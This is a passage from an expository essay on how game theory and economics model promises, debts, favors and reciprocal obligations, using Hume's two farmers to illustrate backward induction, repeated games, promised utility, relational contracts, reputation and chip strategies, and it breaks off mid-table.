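# Promises, Debts and Reciprocal Obligations in Game Theory and Multi-Agent AI

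## What it means to owe something, and why standard game theory leaves it out

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists use it to predict how people, firms and software agents will treat one another. In its standard methods, a player chooses at each point by weighing the results that can still follow. But someone who has made a promise, borrowed money or accepted a favor has a reason to act that comes from a past event, and that reason seems to survive even when acting on it brings no further benefit. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to explain such reasons, and computer scientists now face a version of the same problem when they build artificial agents that make agreements.

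The philosopher David Hume gave an early statement of the difficulty in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbors grow corn. One field ripens today and the other tomorrow. Each farmer would profit from the other's help with the harvest, but neither feels any kindness for the other. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return, so he stays home today. His neighbor does the same tomorrow, and, in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

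### The farmers as a game

Suppose that a day's help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other farmer's by 3. Farmer B's corn ripens first, so farmer A must decide first whether to help. If A helps, B decides the next day whether to help in return. If A refuses, B does not help either, and both end at 0. If both help, each gains 3 and loses 1, ending at 2. If only A helps, A ends at −1 and B at 3.

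This is a game in the technical sense. Osborne's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2004) defines such a game by four parts: the players, every complete sequence of actions that could occur (a "terminal history"), a rule that fixes whose turn it is, and each player's preferences over the terminal histories. A payoff is a number that represents those preferences, with higher numbers for histories the player likes better. A strategy is a full plan that names an action for every point at which the player might have to move. B's strategy therefore includes what B would do if A helped, even if A never does.

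| | B repays if helped | B does not repay |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(A's payoff comes first in each cell.)

Backward induction solves the game from its last decision. Once A has helped, B's corn is in the barn whatever B does next. B gets 2 by repaying and 3 by staying at home, so B stays at home. A can foresee this, and since helping would then bring A −1 and refusing brings 0, A refuses. Both farmers end with 0, although each could have had 2. Backward induction sets the probability p that B repays at zero, but A would need only a little trust in B to help. Helping has an expected payoff of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive whenever p exceeds one third.

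A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Three of the four cells in the table are not equilibria. If A helps and B repays, B gains by not repaying. If A helps and B does not repay, A gains by refusing. If A refuses but B would repay, A gains by helping. The only equilibrium is the cell in which A refuses to help and B would not repay.

In other games Nash equilibrium is too permissive, in a way that matters for promises. In an example of Osborne's, a challenger decides whether to enter a market, and if it enters, the incumbent decides whether to fight. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters and the incumbent gives way, it gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1. If they fight, both get 0. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, since the incumbent never has to carry out its plan. But if the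 challenger did enter, the incumbent would do better to give way, so an announcement beforehand that it will fight is not credible. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this case by requiring that no player could gain by deviating at any point the game could reach, including points that the equilibrium never reaches.

A promise from B to repay also makes no difference. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and sending it changes none of the payoffs in the table. B reasons like the "Foole", an imagined objector in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). As *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007) reconstructs his argument, the Foole already has what he was to gain from the agreement, so performing his part would be a loss with no expected benefit.

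People often cooperate more than self-interest predicts. In the trust game, a laboratory experiment that resembles the farmers' problem, a first player can send money to a second, who receives more than was sent and may return any part of it or nothing. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing and the first, expecting this, would send nothing. According to Culp and Schumacher (2011), the first economists to run the experiment, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe in 1995, found that student subjects sent half their money on average and that the average return was 95 percent of the amount sent, so first players lost slightly on average by sending money. Many people evidently repay, but these results don't establish why, since a sense of debt, kindness to strangers and a dislike of unequal shares could all produce them.

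### Promises, debts, favors and gratitude

"Owing" covers several relations, and they differ in ways that a model must respect.

A promise is voluntary and creates a duty to a particular party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts this with the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone. A promise also needs acceptance. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, quoted in the entry, compares it to a gift, which nobody can force on an unwilling recipient. Once B has promised A a day's work and A has accepted, A gains what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a temporary authority over that one matter. A can insist on the work or release B from the duty. Hobbes used this power of release to argue that nobody can be bound to himself, since "he that can bind, can release."

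A debt is a definite amount, usually due at a definite time, and it does not depend on how badly the creditor needs repayment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes a "debt theory" of what grown children owe their parents, under which the child must repay whatever the parent invested, regardless of the parent's needs. Similarly, if A lends B one day of labor on agreed terms, B owes one day of labor even if A no longer needs the help.

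If A helps B without setting any terms, B owes A a favor, and both its size and its date are open. Philosophers disagree about exactly which acts a favor calls for. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, the beneficiary should be inclined to do something roughly as large in the future, with much discretion over what and when. Some philosophers add that a return should not come too soon or match the gift too closely, because it would then look like payment and so like a rejection of the gift. The discretion is limited, because a beneficiary who refuses a reasonable request from a benefactor in need has fallen short.

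Gratitude is a response to kindness and involves more than returning a favor. On most accounts it includes beliefs about the benefactor, goodwill, thanks and a readiness to help. It also depends on why the benefactor acted. Several philosophers hold that a favor done to acquire a claim is closer to a loan and earns less gratitude or none. Hume made the same point about the farmers when he argued that self-interest in the benefactor weakens the obligation, which is one reason he thought gratitude only a "slender security" for exchange.

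Most philosophers agree that a benefactor has no right to demand gratitude, but they disagree about whether gratitude can still be an obligation. Skeptics start from the premise that if one person owes another something, the other has a right to it. Benefactors have no right to gratitude, so beneficiaries owe them nothing in the strict sense, however badly ingratitude reflects on them. McConnell (2023) accepts that the benefactor cannot demand a return but rejects the premise, since not every duty has a matching right. He argues that supporting a friend in a crisis is a real duty, though others may not enforce it. Martin, in *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, describes an intermediate standing. Having invested in someone, a benefactor may urge gratitude but not demand it, and may feel let down by ingratitude but not resentful of it. If Martin is right, a model in which A either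 has a claim or has none will fit promises and debts but misdescribe gratitude.

### What a formal model would have to capture

Obligation depends on the past. In two versions of the farmers' story, B's corn is safely in, and B can now spend 1 to give A 3. In the first version, A brought the corn in. In the second, A did nothing and B was lucky with the weather. The choices and gains still ahead are identical, but B owes A a day's work only in the first version.

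A debt is also owed to a particular person. Add a third farmer, C, who would gain 4 from B's help where A would gain 3. A perfectly benevolent B, who cares only about the total good, would help C and leave the debt to A unpaid. The same B would have helped A in the lucky-weather version too, when B owed nothing. So giving the agents in a model concern for others does not give them a sense of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises describes a similar objection to act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. The objection is that a past promise has no direct bearing on what the theory recommends. One critic, Hodgson, argued in 1967 that promising could not even begin among people who knew one another to be consistent act utilitarians, since each would expect the others to recalculate which act was best when the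 time came to keep a promise.

A can also release B from the obligation by saying "never mind". B is then free to stay at home, even though nothing about the corn or labor has changed. C cannot release B by saying the same words.

Excuses, by contrast, do not depend on the creditor's wishes. If B cannot repay because of a broken leg, B does no wrong. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, includes an exception for "certain excusing conditions" in the rule of promising. Other facts prevent a promise from binding at all. Hume mentions words spoken in jest, or by someone who does not know their meaning. He also compares a wounded man who promises money to a surgeon with a man who promises money to a robber. Both men act from fear, but only the wounded man has to pay. Hume took this difference as evidence that the rules of promising serve public convenience. Whatever the explanation, a model needs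 to represent how a promise came about as well as its wording.

The last feature, that an obligation still binds when breaking it would be advantageous, causes the most trouble for standard theory. B can't justify breaking the promise to A by saying that it would save a day's labor. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that a promise gives B a reason to do the work and also a second-order reason, which he called exclusionary, to disregard most ordinary reasons against doing it. A hard limiting case is a promise made on a desert island to a companion who then dies. Nobody else knows of the promise and the dead companion cannot be disappointed, but many people judge that it still binds.

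### Payoffs over outcomes and payoffs over histories

Economic models often define payoffs by material results alone, here corn gained minus labor spent, which leaves out most of these features. The story could end with B cheating A, A releasing B, or B breaking a leg. Leaving aside the cost of the injury, A finishes at −1 and B at 3 in all three cases, so a payoff that depends only on those two numbers cannot distinguish a wrong from a waiver or an accident.

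Game theory does not require payoffs to measure material or selfish gain. In Osborne's general model, players have preferences over whole terminal histories, and they may care about more than material outcomes such as profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many economists use "utility" for whatever an agent's behavior consistently promotes, which makes "agents maximize their utility" true by definition.

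We can therefore easily add an obligation to the farmers' game without contradicting any theorem of game theory. Suppose B loses an amount k whenever A has helped and B fails to repay without having been released or excused. B now gets 3 − k from cheating and 2 from repaying, so B repays if k is greater than 1. A foresees this and helps, and both farmers get 2.

But the formula gives this answer only because the modeler built it in. The same mathematics could describe a B who feels the loss only toward tall neighbors, or only after keeping a promise. The definition of a game doesn't determine which histories matter, who counts as released, or what counts as an excuse. A large enough gain can also outweigh k. Suppose k is 2 and a stranger offers B other work on the same day for a net gain of 2. Breaking the promise now brings B 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, which is more than the 2 from keeping it, so B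 leaves A's corn in the field. On Raz's account, the promise excludes considerations like the stranger's offer. An enormous k would imitate exclusion, but B would then also walk past a burning house to reach A's field unless the modeler had listed fires among the excuses.

### Honoring an obligation and reciprocating strategically

Two farmers may both repay for different reasons. Strategic reciprocation means fulfilling an obligation only because a breach would lose more later than it gains now. Honoring an obligation means fulfilling it because one owes it, even when a breach would bring a material gain after all later consequences are counted. The gain has to be material because, if the payoff included the loss k, a B who repays would by definition have nothing to gain from breach, and the distinction would disappear.

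Hume made nearly the same distinction. In what he called the interested commerce of mankind, I serve you because I expect you to return the service in the hope of receiving another. A friend, by contrast, may repay me "without any view but that of recompensing my past services." Hume thought promises originally belonged to interested commerce, because whoever says "I promise" accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if they fail to keep their word. He thought a moral sentiment joins this self-interest only later and becomes a new obligation.

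How much the motive matters depends on what is owed. A debtor who pays only to protect a credit rating has still paid, and the creditor has no complaint. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on gratitude reports near-unanimous agreement that someone who returns a favor merely to keep the favors coming is not being grateful. With promises and debts, people who act from obligation behave differently from people who act from self-interest only when there is no incentive left to perform, for example when B is about to leave the district for good and nobody will ever hear what happened.

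The competing accounts of obligation differ over what, if anything, moves B in that case. One holds that obligations are incentives created by repeated play. Vanderschraaf finds this account in both Hobbes and Hume, who argued that a known promise-breaker loses future partners. That loss deters only people who give the future enough weight. In a refinement of this account, people keep track of favors and help those whose balance is in order. Another view is that B's promise is credible only if it is backed by a court, a deposit or some other commitment device. Many behavioral economists treat the obligation as part of B's preferences, so that B repays because B dislikes breaking promises or disappointing A. Others appeal to a preference for returning kindness, which doesn't require a promise. Contractualists identify obligations with the terms that suitably placed parties would agree to,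 and T. M. Scanlon's account of promising belongs to this family. Some logicians and computer scientists treat an obligation as an explicit entry in a ledger of who owes what to whom, with its own rules for creation, performance and release.

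## The view that obligations are incentives created by repeated play

On this view, B owes A a day's work in the sense that the two farmers have settled into a pattern in which B repays, and B would lose more later by breaking it than a day at home is worth now. B can be as selfish as the farmer in Hume's story, and the only difference is that the two farmers will have another harvest next year.

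### The harvest comes round again

Suppose A and B play their game every year, with no known last year, and each values a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff this year. The discount factor δ can also account for the risk that the relationship ends. A farmer who cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the neighbor will move away, has a δ of 0.9.

Farmer A helps and farmer B repays as long as neither has ever failed to do so. After any failure by either, A never helps again and B never repays. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy.

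Consider B once A has brought in the corn. Repaying costs 1. Staying at home saves that 1 but forfeits a payoff of 2 in every later year, and those payoffs are worth

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

So B repays if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, so B doesn't need to be very patient. At a δ of 0.9, B gains 1 by cheating and loses 18.

A has no reason to deviate, since refusing to help would replace a payoff of 2 with 0. The threat is also credible, because "A refuses, B would not repay" is the equilibrium of the single game. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with the general result that if some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the single game, sufficiently patient players can sustain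 it by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever.

This view explains a good deal with few assumptions. B's strategy depends on what happened before, so B can repay A after a day's help and do nothing in a year when good weather made A's help unnecessary. B repays A rather than C, who would gain more, because A will otherwise stop helping. Promises also become useful. In the single game B's promise was cheap talk, but when repeated play could sustain several patterns of behavior, announcing one of them can help the farmers settle on it. A critic cannot easily point to the courts as a source of obligation outside the game, since judges and bailiffs also need reasons to do their jobs. Watson writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement."

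### The folk theorem, and how little it rules out

The general result about repeated games is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It uses the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In the farmers' game this is 0 for both players, because A can always refuse to help and B can always stay at home.

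Fudenberg and Maskin prove the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting. The theorem covers any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together and that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. If the game never ends, everyone sees what everyone did, and the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. These conditions are enough for two players. With three or more, the theorem also requires full dimensionality, which roughly means that the group can reward one player without also rewarding all the others.

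The extra condition is needed because punishing often harms the punisher, and a threat to hold a cheat down to the minimax payoff isn't credible if the punishers would rather not carry it out. An older solution was to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish *that* person, and so on. With discounting, these penalties may have to grow at every level until they are impossible to impose. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player construction, both players instead hold each other down for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. In larger groups, those who carried out a punishment are rewarded afterwards, and the extra condition makes these rewards possible. The farmers don't move simultaneously, but *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) proves a corresponding theorem for games in which players take turns, using a modified minimax payoff.

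The theorem shows that cooperation can be sustained, but it doesn't determine what B owes. Suppose B repays only every second year. A's payoffs then alternate between −1 and 2, and B's between 3 and 2. If either farmer departs from this pattern, all help stops for good. B is happy to comply. A is most tempted to stop at the start of a year when B won't repay. A's future payoffs are then worth −1 + 2δ − δ² + 2δ³ − …, or (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ²), which is at least zero whenever δ is 1/2 or more. So a moderately patient A will go on helping a neighbor who openly cheats every other year. This arrangement is an equilibrium, as are full repayment and never helping at all. If the farmers are very patient, there are also equilibria in which B's average payoff is almost 8/3 and A's is barely above zero.

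A defender of the incentive view can reply that obligations differ between communities, and that custom or an explicit promise determines which pattern a community follows. That seems right about how a pattern starts. But the defender must then say that A owes B help in the bad years in the same sense that B owes A repayment in the good ones. Judging the arrangement unfair requires a standard from outside the equilibrium.

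Economists have tried stricter definitions of equilibrium. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires each strategy to be optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, so that it does not depend on exactly how patient the players are. When players see one another's actions, a large set of payoffs can still be sustained, though a smaller one than under the folk theorem. The requirement excludes more payoffs as information gets worse. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies how promises and punishments in later rounds can deter groups from breaking an arrangement together, as when two farmers agree to drop a third.

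### Promised utility

A full strategy names an action after every possible past, and the number of possible pasts grows every year. Economists therefore often summarize the past by a single number for each player, the payoff w that the player can now expect from the rest of the game. They usually state it as an average per round, so that a steady 2 a year counts as 2. If u is today's payoff and w′ is the number with which the player will enter the next round, then

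w = (1 − δ)u + δw′.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, reports that macroeconomists call the continuation payoff "promised utility." Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, call their version of the equation the promise-keeping constraint. If a player enters the year with a promise of w, this year's payoff and next year's promise must together provide w. A player who gets less this year must therefore get a larger promise for next year.

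Suppose δ is 0.8 and the farmers are repaying each other in full, so B enters year 1 with a promise of 2. A storm flattens part of A's field and B has to work two days on it, so B's payoff this year is 3 − 2 = 1. The constraint requires 2 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8w′, so w′ is 1.8/0.8 = 2.25. B must therefore get more than the usual 2 from next year on.

| Year | Days B works for A | B's payoff, u | Promise at the start, w | Promise for next year, w′ |
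|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.0625 |
| 3 | 0.6875 | 2.3125 | 2.0625 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

B gets the whole of year 2 off and almost a third of a day off in year 3. B worked only one extra day, and the difference is interest. At a δ of 0.8, a day owed this year grows to 1.25 days next year. B takes 1 of those days off in year 2, and the remaining 0.25 grows to 0.3125 in year 3.

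The plan also works only if neither A nor B would do better by abandoning it. If B refused to work in year 1 and the relationship ended, B's average payoff would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, well short of 2. In year 2, A has to bring in B's corn for nothing, but doing so gives A an average payoff of 1.25 from then on, compared with 0 for refusing.

Some promises are impossible to deliver. If δ were 1/2, the same storm would require a w′ of 3, and no arrangement gives B that much without pushing A's payoff below zero. Levin compares the method to an employer's promise of rewards and punishments, except that here each promised reward must itself be an equilibrium payoff of the game that follows, since no court will enforce it. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) built their analysis on this idea in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They call a set of payoffs self-generating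 if the players can deliver each payoff in it through an action today and promises of future payoffs from the same set, and nobody gains by deviating. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. In the farmers' game, the set containing just (0, 0) and (2, 2) is self-generating when δ is at least 1/3, which is the trigger strategy in another notation.

Golosov and colleagues use promised utility to study insurance. In their main example, people learn privately how urgently they need to consume this year, and a planner must rely on what they report. With two levels of need, the planner gives more now to those who report the urgent one and lowers what it promises them for later. People whose need is mild then have no reason to exaggerate. This arrangement closely resembles borrowing, although the model has no loan contracts. Chip strategies record the same kind of balance in tokens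 that people can count, with a token passing from the receiver to the giver for every favor.

### Contracts that no court enforces

Much of working life depends on agreements of this kind, which economists call relational contracts. For example, a manager promises a bonus for good work, although no judge could measure its quality, and pays it because the staff would otherwise stop trying. *Relational Contracts*, by Macchiavello and Morjaria, describes such agreements as ubiquitous within and between organizations.

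*Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) surveys the theory. The basic condition is that a party keeps the agreement if the difference between the value of its future with the relationship and without it is at least 1/δ times what it would gain today from a breach. For farmer B this is 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/δ, which again gives δ ≥ 1/3.

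This view's leading example is a steady wage. A firm pays the same in good years and bad, and so in effect insures its workers. In a boom a worker could earn more elsewhere, and in a slump the firm could hire more cheaply. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall showed in 1988 that the arrangement can hold without a court, because a worker who leaves in the boom gives up protection in the next slump, and a firm that cuts pay in the slump gives up cheap labor in the next boom. The arrangement fails if the worker could get an equally good future anywhere else, because the worker then loses nothing by leaving the first time the market wage exceeds the agreed one.

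When the parties can pay each other, they can pool what they stand to lose. Suppose shirking would gain a worker 3, and the future of the job is worth 2 to the worker and 4 to the firm. Without a bonus, the worker shirks. If the firm promises a bonus of 1.5 for good work this year, the worker has 3.5 to lose and does the work. The firm pays the bonus because withholding it would save 1.5 but lose the firm 4. W. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson worked out the general rule in 1989. Whether the parties can sustain cooperation depends on whether the total future gain exceeds the total temptation, since payments can distribute that gain between them as needed. A generous wage today would not have the same effect as the bonus, because only next year's wage gives the worker a reason not to shirk, and a generous wage today is no assurance of another next year.

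Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studies agreements in which only one side can break the current terms. For example, an employer must honor this year's terms, but a worker can take the pay and shirk. Ray finds that efficient agreements of this kind always end in a phase that is as good as possible for the party who could renege. In one version of the employment example, the worker gets no surplus in the early years and works longer hours each year. Later the hours level off, the wage rises, and the worker gets all the surplus. Loans likewise start small and on hard terms, then become larger and on good terms. In Ray's model, the senior worker's high pay serves to discourage shirking in the earlier years, though an observer might mistake it for gratitude.

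### Dealing with strangers

If B meets a different neighbor every year, this year's neighbor cannot punish B next year. The next neighbor still can, if neighbors tell each other how B behaved.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from the entry game, in which an incumbent faces a series of challengers one at a time. If everybody knows the payoffs and the number of challengers, the incumbent gives way to the last one, so it gains nothing by fighting the one before, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson then add a small chance that the incumbent enjoys fighting. Even an ordinary incumbent will then fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy fighting. In their example, challengers initially believe there is a one-in-ten chance that the incumbent enjoys fighting, and they stay out until only three of them are left,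 however many there were at the start.

The same reasoning works for the farmers. Suppose B meets a new neighbor every year for a known number of years, and each neighbor can see B's record. The neighbors initially think there is a one in a hundred chance that B is a person who always repays. In the last year a selfish B won't repay, so the neighbor helps only if the chance that B always repays exceeds one third. A year earlier, a selfish B sometimes repays to look honest, so a chance of one ninth is enough. Each earlier year divides the required chance by three, so help and repayment are both certain in every year except the last five.

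B's reputation is a reputation for being someone who honors obligations. If the neighbors were sure that no such people existed, they would learn nothing from a good record, and cooperation would unravel. The strategic B therefore depends on others believing in such people, whom the incentive view was supposed to do without. Its defenders can answer that the belief may be very weak and does not have to be true of B. Fudenberg and Maskin raise a different worry, that a long finite game can support nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows, given a suitable choice of which unusual type might exist.

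Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, reached a conclusion that depends much less on that choice. One patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents. If there is any chance that the patient player is a type who always takes the action that player would most like to commit to, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly the payoff that the commitment would bring. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains why. Suppose customers buy only if they think good quality is at least one-third likely, and later see the quality whether or not they bought. Each time they stay away and the quality is good, their belief that the firm is the committed type more than triples. If that belief starts at one in a hundred, this can happen at most four times before they buy, because a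 probability can't exceed 1.

This argument requires others to see whether B repays, but in the farmers' game, if a neighbor refuses to help, nobody finds out whether B would have repaid. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying when players move in turn, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. If B starts badly enough, B might never get the chance to do better.

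Reputations can also wear out. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for cases in which observers see only noisy evidence of what the patient player did. Once observers are nearly convinced that the player is trustworthy, a bad result hardly changes their minds, so the player cheats now and then, and in the long run they detect it from the accumulated evidence. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, newcomers see only a limited number of past rounds, and a patient player whose visible record is spotless always exploits the next partner.

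A reputation for keeping one's word can be worth more than a reputation for always doing the same thing. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, describe a firm for which high quality is cheap in half of all periods and expensive in the others. If it always supplied high quality, it would earn 1 in the cheap periods and lose 1 in the expensive ones, averaging 0. If it announces truthfully what it will supply, customers buy in the cheap periods and stay away in the others, and it averages 1/2. Customers see the current announcement and a record of whether past announcements came true, but they can't tell a lie from bad luck. Lincoln Electric had this problem in 1992, when losses abroad wiped out the profits it had promised to share with its workers. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient firm can still do about as well as if it could commit, provided that any of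 its options might sometimes be unavailable and that it usually knows in advance which ones will be.

### Image scores and standing

In larger groups, anyone may need help from anyone else, and people who judge others have reputations of their own to protect. In 1998, the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest reputation system, called image scoring. A person's score rises when they help someone and falls when they refuse, and people help those whose scores are high enough. In their simulations, cooperation could spread even though the same two individuals almost never met twice.

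A problem arises when B cheats A and then asks C for help. C ought to refuse, because otherwise B loses nothing by cheating. But refusing lowers C's score, so D, who sees only the score, refuses to help C and loses points too. A selfish C will expect this and help B after all, so B escapes the punishment that was supposed to keep B honest.

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a better rule in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Everyone starts in good standing. You lose it by refusing to help someone in good standing, and you can regain it by helping. You keep it if you refuse someone in bad standing, so if B has defaulted, C can turn B away and D will still help C.

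To apply Sugden's rule, D has to know what C did, whom C refused and what standing that person had. The last two are second-order information, which an image score leaves out. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that could sustain cooperation. They let a person's new reputation, good or bad, depend on whether the person helped, the person's own reputation, and the recipient's. That makes eight situations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning reputations. They combined each with the 16 possible rules for deciding whom to help, and found eight combinations, now called the leading eight, that keep cooperation high and that selfish newcomers can't invade.

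Under all eight rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, and a good person who refuses to help a bad one stays good. The rules differ in the reputation they assign to someone who helps a bad person, and to a bad person who refuses to help another bad person. Image scoring is not among the eight because it gives a good person a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad one.

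Standing comes closer to ordinary talk of obligation than anything else in this literature, since it distinguishes a wrong from a fair response to a wrong. But it relies on people agreeing about each other's reputations, which Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed they do. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues instead let each person form private opinions from incomplete and sometimes mistaken observations, and the leading eight did much worse. If C thinks B is a cheat and D does not, C's justified refusal to help B looks to D like a default.

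### Four places where the incentive might run out

If both farmers know which harvest will be the last, backward induction rules out help in every year. Real relationships seldom have a definite last round, and a constant chance of ending only lowers δ. Kreps and Wilson showed that even when the end date is certain, a small doubt about B's character can restore cooperation for most of the game. Consistent with this, people often cooperate early in games with a known end, an observation that Fahn and colleagues trace back to experiments in the 1950s. Researchers have since varied the number of rounds for language models too. But doubt about B's character restores cooperation only in the earlier rounds, because a selfish B still cheats at the last harvest and would be making a mistake by helping.

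**Breaches that nobody sees.** Players who can't see each other's actions can still punish on evidence that only suggests a breach. In an example of Levin's, two players each earn 1 if both cooperate, but they see only a good or a bad result. After a bad result, both stop cooperating until a good one appears. Suppose that good results come up 90 percent of the time when both cooperate, 50 percent when one cheats and 20 percent when both do. With a δ of 0.95, Levin's formulas give each cooperating player an average of about 0.72, compared with 1 under perfect observation. The players lose the other 0.28 because they punish bad luck. Both know that nobody cheats while cooperation lasts in this equilibrium, but they still stop cooperating after a bad result, because cheating would be safe if they excused bad results. Patient players can get close to the full payoff when the evidence is rich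 enough to show both that someone cheated and who it was. Players can't punish a breach that leaves no evidence at all, so on this view the promise to the dead companion on the island has no force.

**Renegotiation after cheating.** Under the trigger strategy, both farmers get 0 forever once B has cheated, so both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. B expects this and therefore cheats. The solution is to choose punishments that the victim doesn't want to cancel. Fahn and colleagues point out that the parties can keep a productive relationship going and shift its benefits away from the one who broke the agreement. Let δ be 1/2, and let A demand 3 units of grain before helping B again. Discounted to the year B cheated, this fine is 1.5, which is more than the 1 that B gained by cheating. B will hand over the grain because renewed cooperation is worth 4, and A won't agree to waive the fine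 because A would lose the grain. Miller, Olsen and Watson, in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, go further and study contracts that the parties expect to renegotiate in every period.

The reply works, but it makes A's power to release B from a debt a weakness. In the repeated game, debtors will soon have no obligation to a creditor known to release them easily.

**Changing names.** B can cheat, move to the next valley and introduce himself as somebody else. Online, this takes a minute. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analyzed the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). One solution is to make newcomers pay an entry fee or put up with poor treatment until they have a record. The calculation is the same as for the fine. With a δ of 1/2, a newcomer must lose at least 2 on arrival, because B would bear that loss a year after gaining 1 from cheating.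 Unlike the fine, the loss also falls on honest people. Friedman and Resnick also considered names that a person can obtain only once, which spare honest newcomers this loss but require a trusted body to issue them.

### Does a promised payoff bind anyone?

Standard theory lacked a formal quantity that carries a past promise forward and constrains what happens next. Promised utility seems to be such a quantity, but in the main insurance model of Golosov and colleagues, the planner keeps its promises because they assume that it can commit itself at the start. The model's promise-keeping constraint determines which plans the economist considers and gives the planner no reason to keep a promise. When they go on to consider planners who can't commit, the simple version of their method fails.

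Messner, Pavoni and Sleet (2010), in *Recursive methods for incentive problems*, similarly describe these constraints as conditions that keep choices consistent from one period to the next. They give promises an "accounting" interpretation, whereas some other quantities that link periods in such models, like capital, have a physical meaning.

The accounts also leave out most of what makes something a promise. In the trigger strategy, B's continuation payoff after cheating is 0. That 0 is technically B's promised utility, although in ordinary language it would be called a threat. The 2.25 with which B enters year 2 could have come from B working an extra day after the storm or from A losing a bet. A model that kept only the number would treat the two cases alike, even when the question is whether A had a good excuse for not paying.

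In the repeated game, A has a reason to bring in B's corn in year 2, because A's average payoff is 1.25 with the relationship and 0 without it. Suppose that in spring A learns B will leave the district after the harvest. The 2.25 was a forecast of what A would find worth doing, and this news changes the forecast. Helping would now take A a day and bring nothing back, so A stays at home. B has worked two days in the storm and gets no help in return, but by the rules of the model A has made no mistake.

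## Keeping accounts of favors owed

In the farmers' yearly game, A always knows whether B could have helped. With real favors, this is often unclear. A friend who says he is busy on Saturday may be busy, or he may want to stay in bed. As in Levin's example, punishing every refusal would punish people who couldn't help, but excusing every refusal would let people cheat safely. One solution is to count only the favors people do and ignore their reasons for refusing others.

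### Favors that only the giver can see coming

The economist Markus Möbius modeled this problem in 2001. In his model, chances to do a favor arrive at random, and only the person who gets the chance knows about it. *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) uses a version with separate periods. In each period, player 1 receives a dollar with probability p, player 2 receives one with the same probability, and otherwise neither does. Whoever receives the dollar can keep it, for a value of 1, or give it to the other player, to whom it is worth γ > 1. A player who gets nothing can't tell whether the other received a dollar and kept it.

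Suppose A and B are neighboring farmers. Each week A has a spare day with probability 0.4, B has one with probability 0.4, and in the remaining weeks neither does. A spare day is worth 1 on the farmer's own field and 3 on the neighbor's. If both always give their spare days away, each averages 1.2 a week, compared with 0.4 if both keep them. But if A doesn't come to help, B can't show that A had a day to give.

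Under a chip strategy, each farmer starts with n chips. Whoever has a spare day gives it to the neighbor and takes one chip in return. A farmer without chips can claim nothing, so the neighbor, who now holds all of them, keeps any spare days until the other has earned a chip back. The chips can be imaginary, since both farmers see every favor and can keep count. (In Möbius's own version, as Olszewski and Safronov describe it, cooperation breaks down altogether once a player has issued a certain number of chips.)

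Here is how six weeks might go with two chips each.

| Week | Who has a spare day | What happens | A's chips | B's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 2 |
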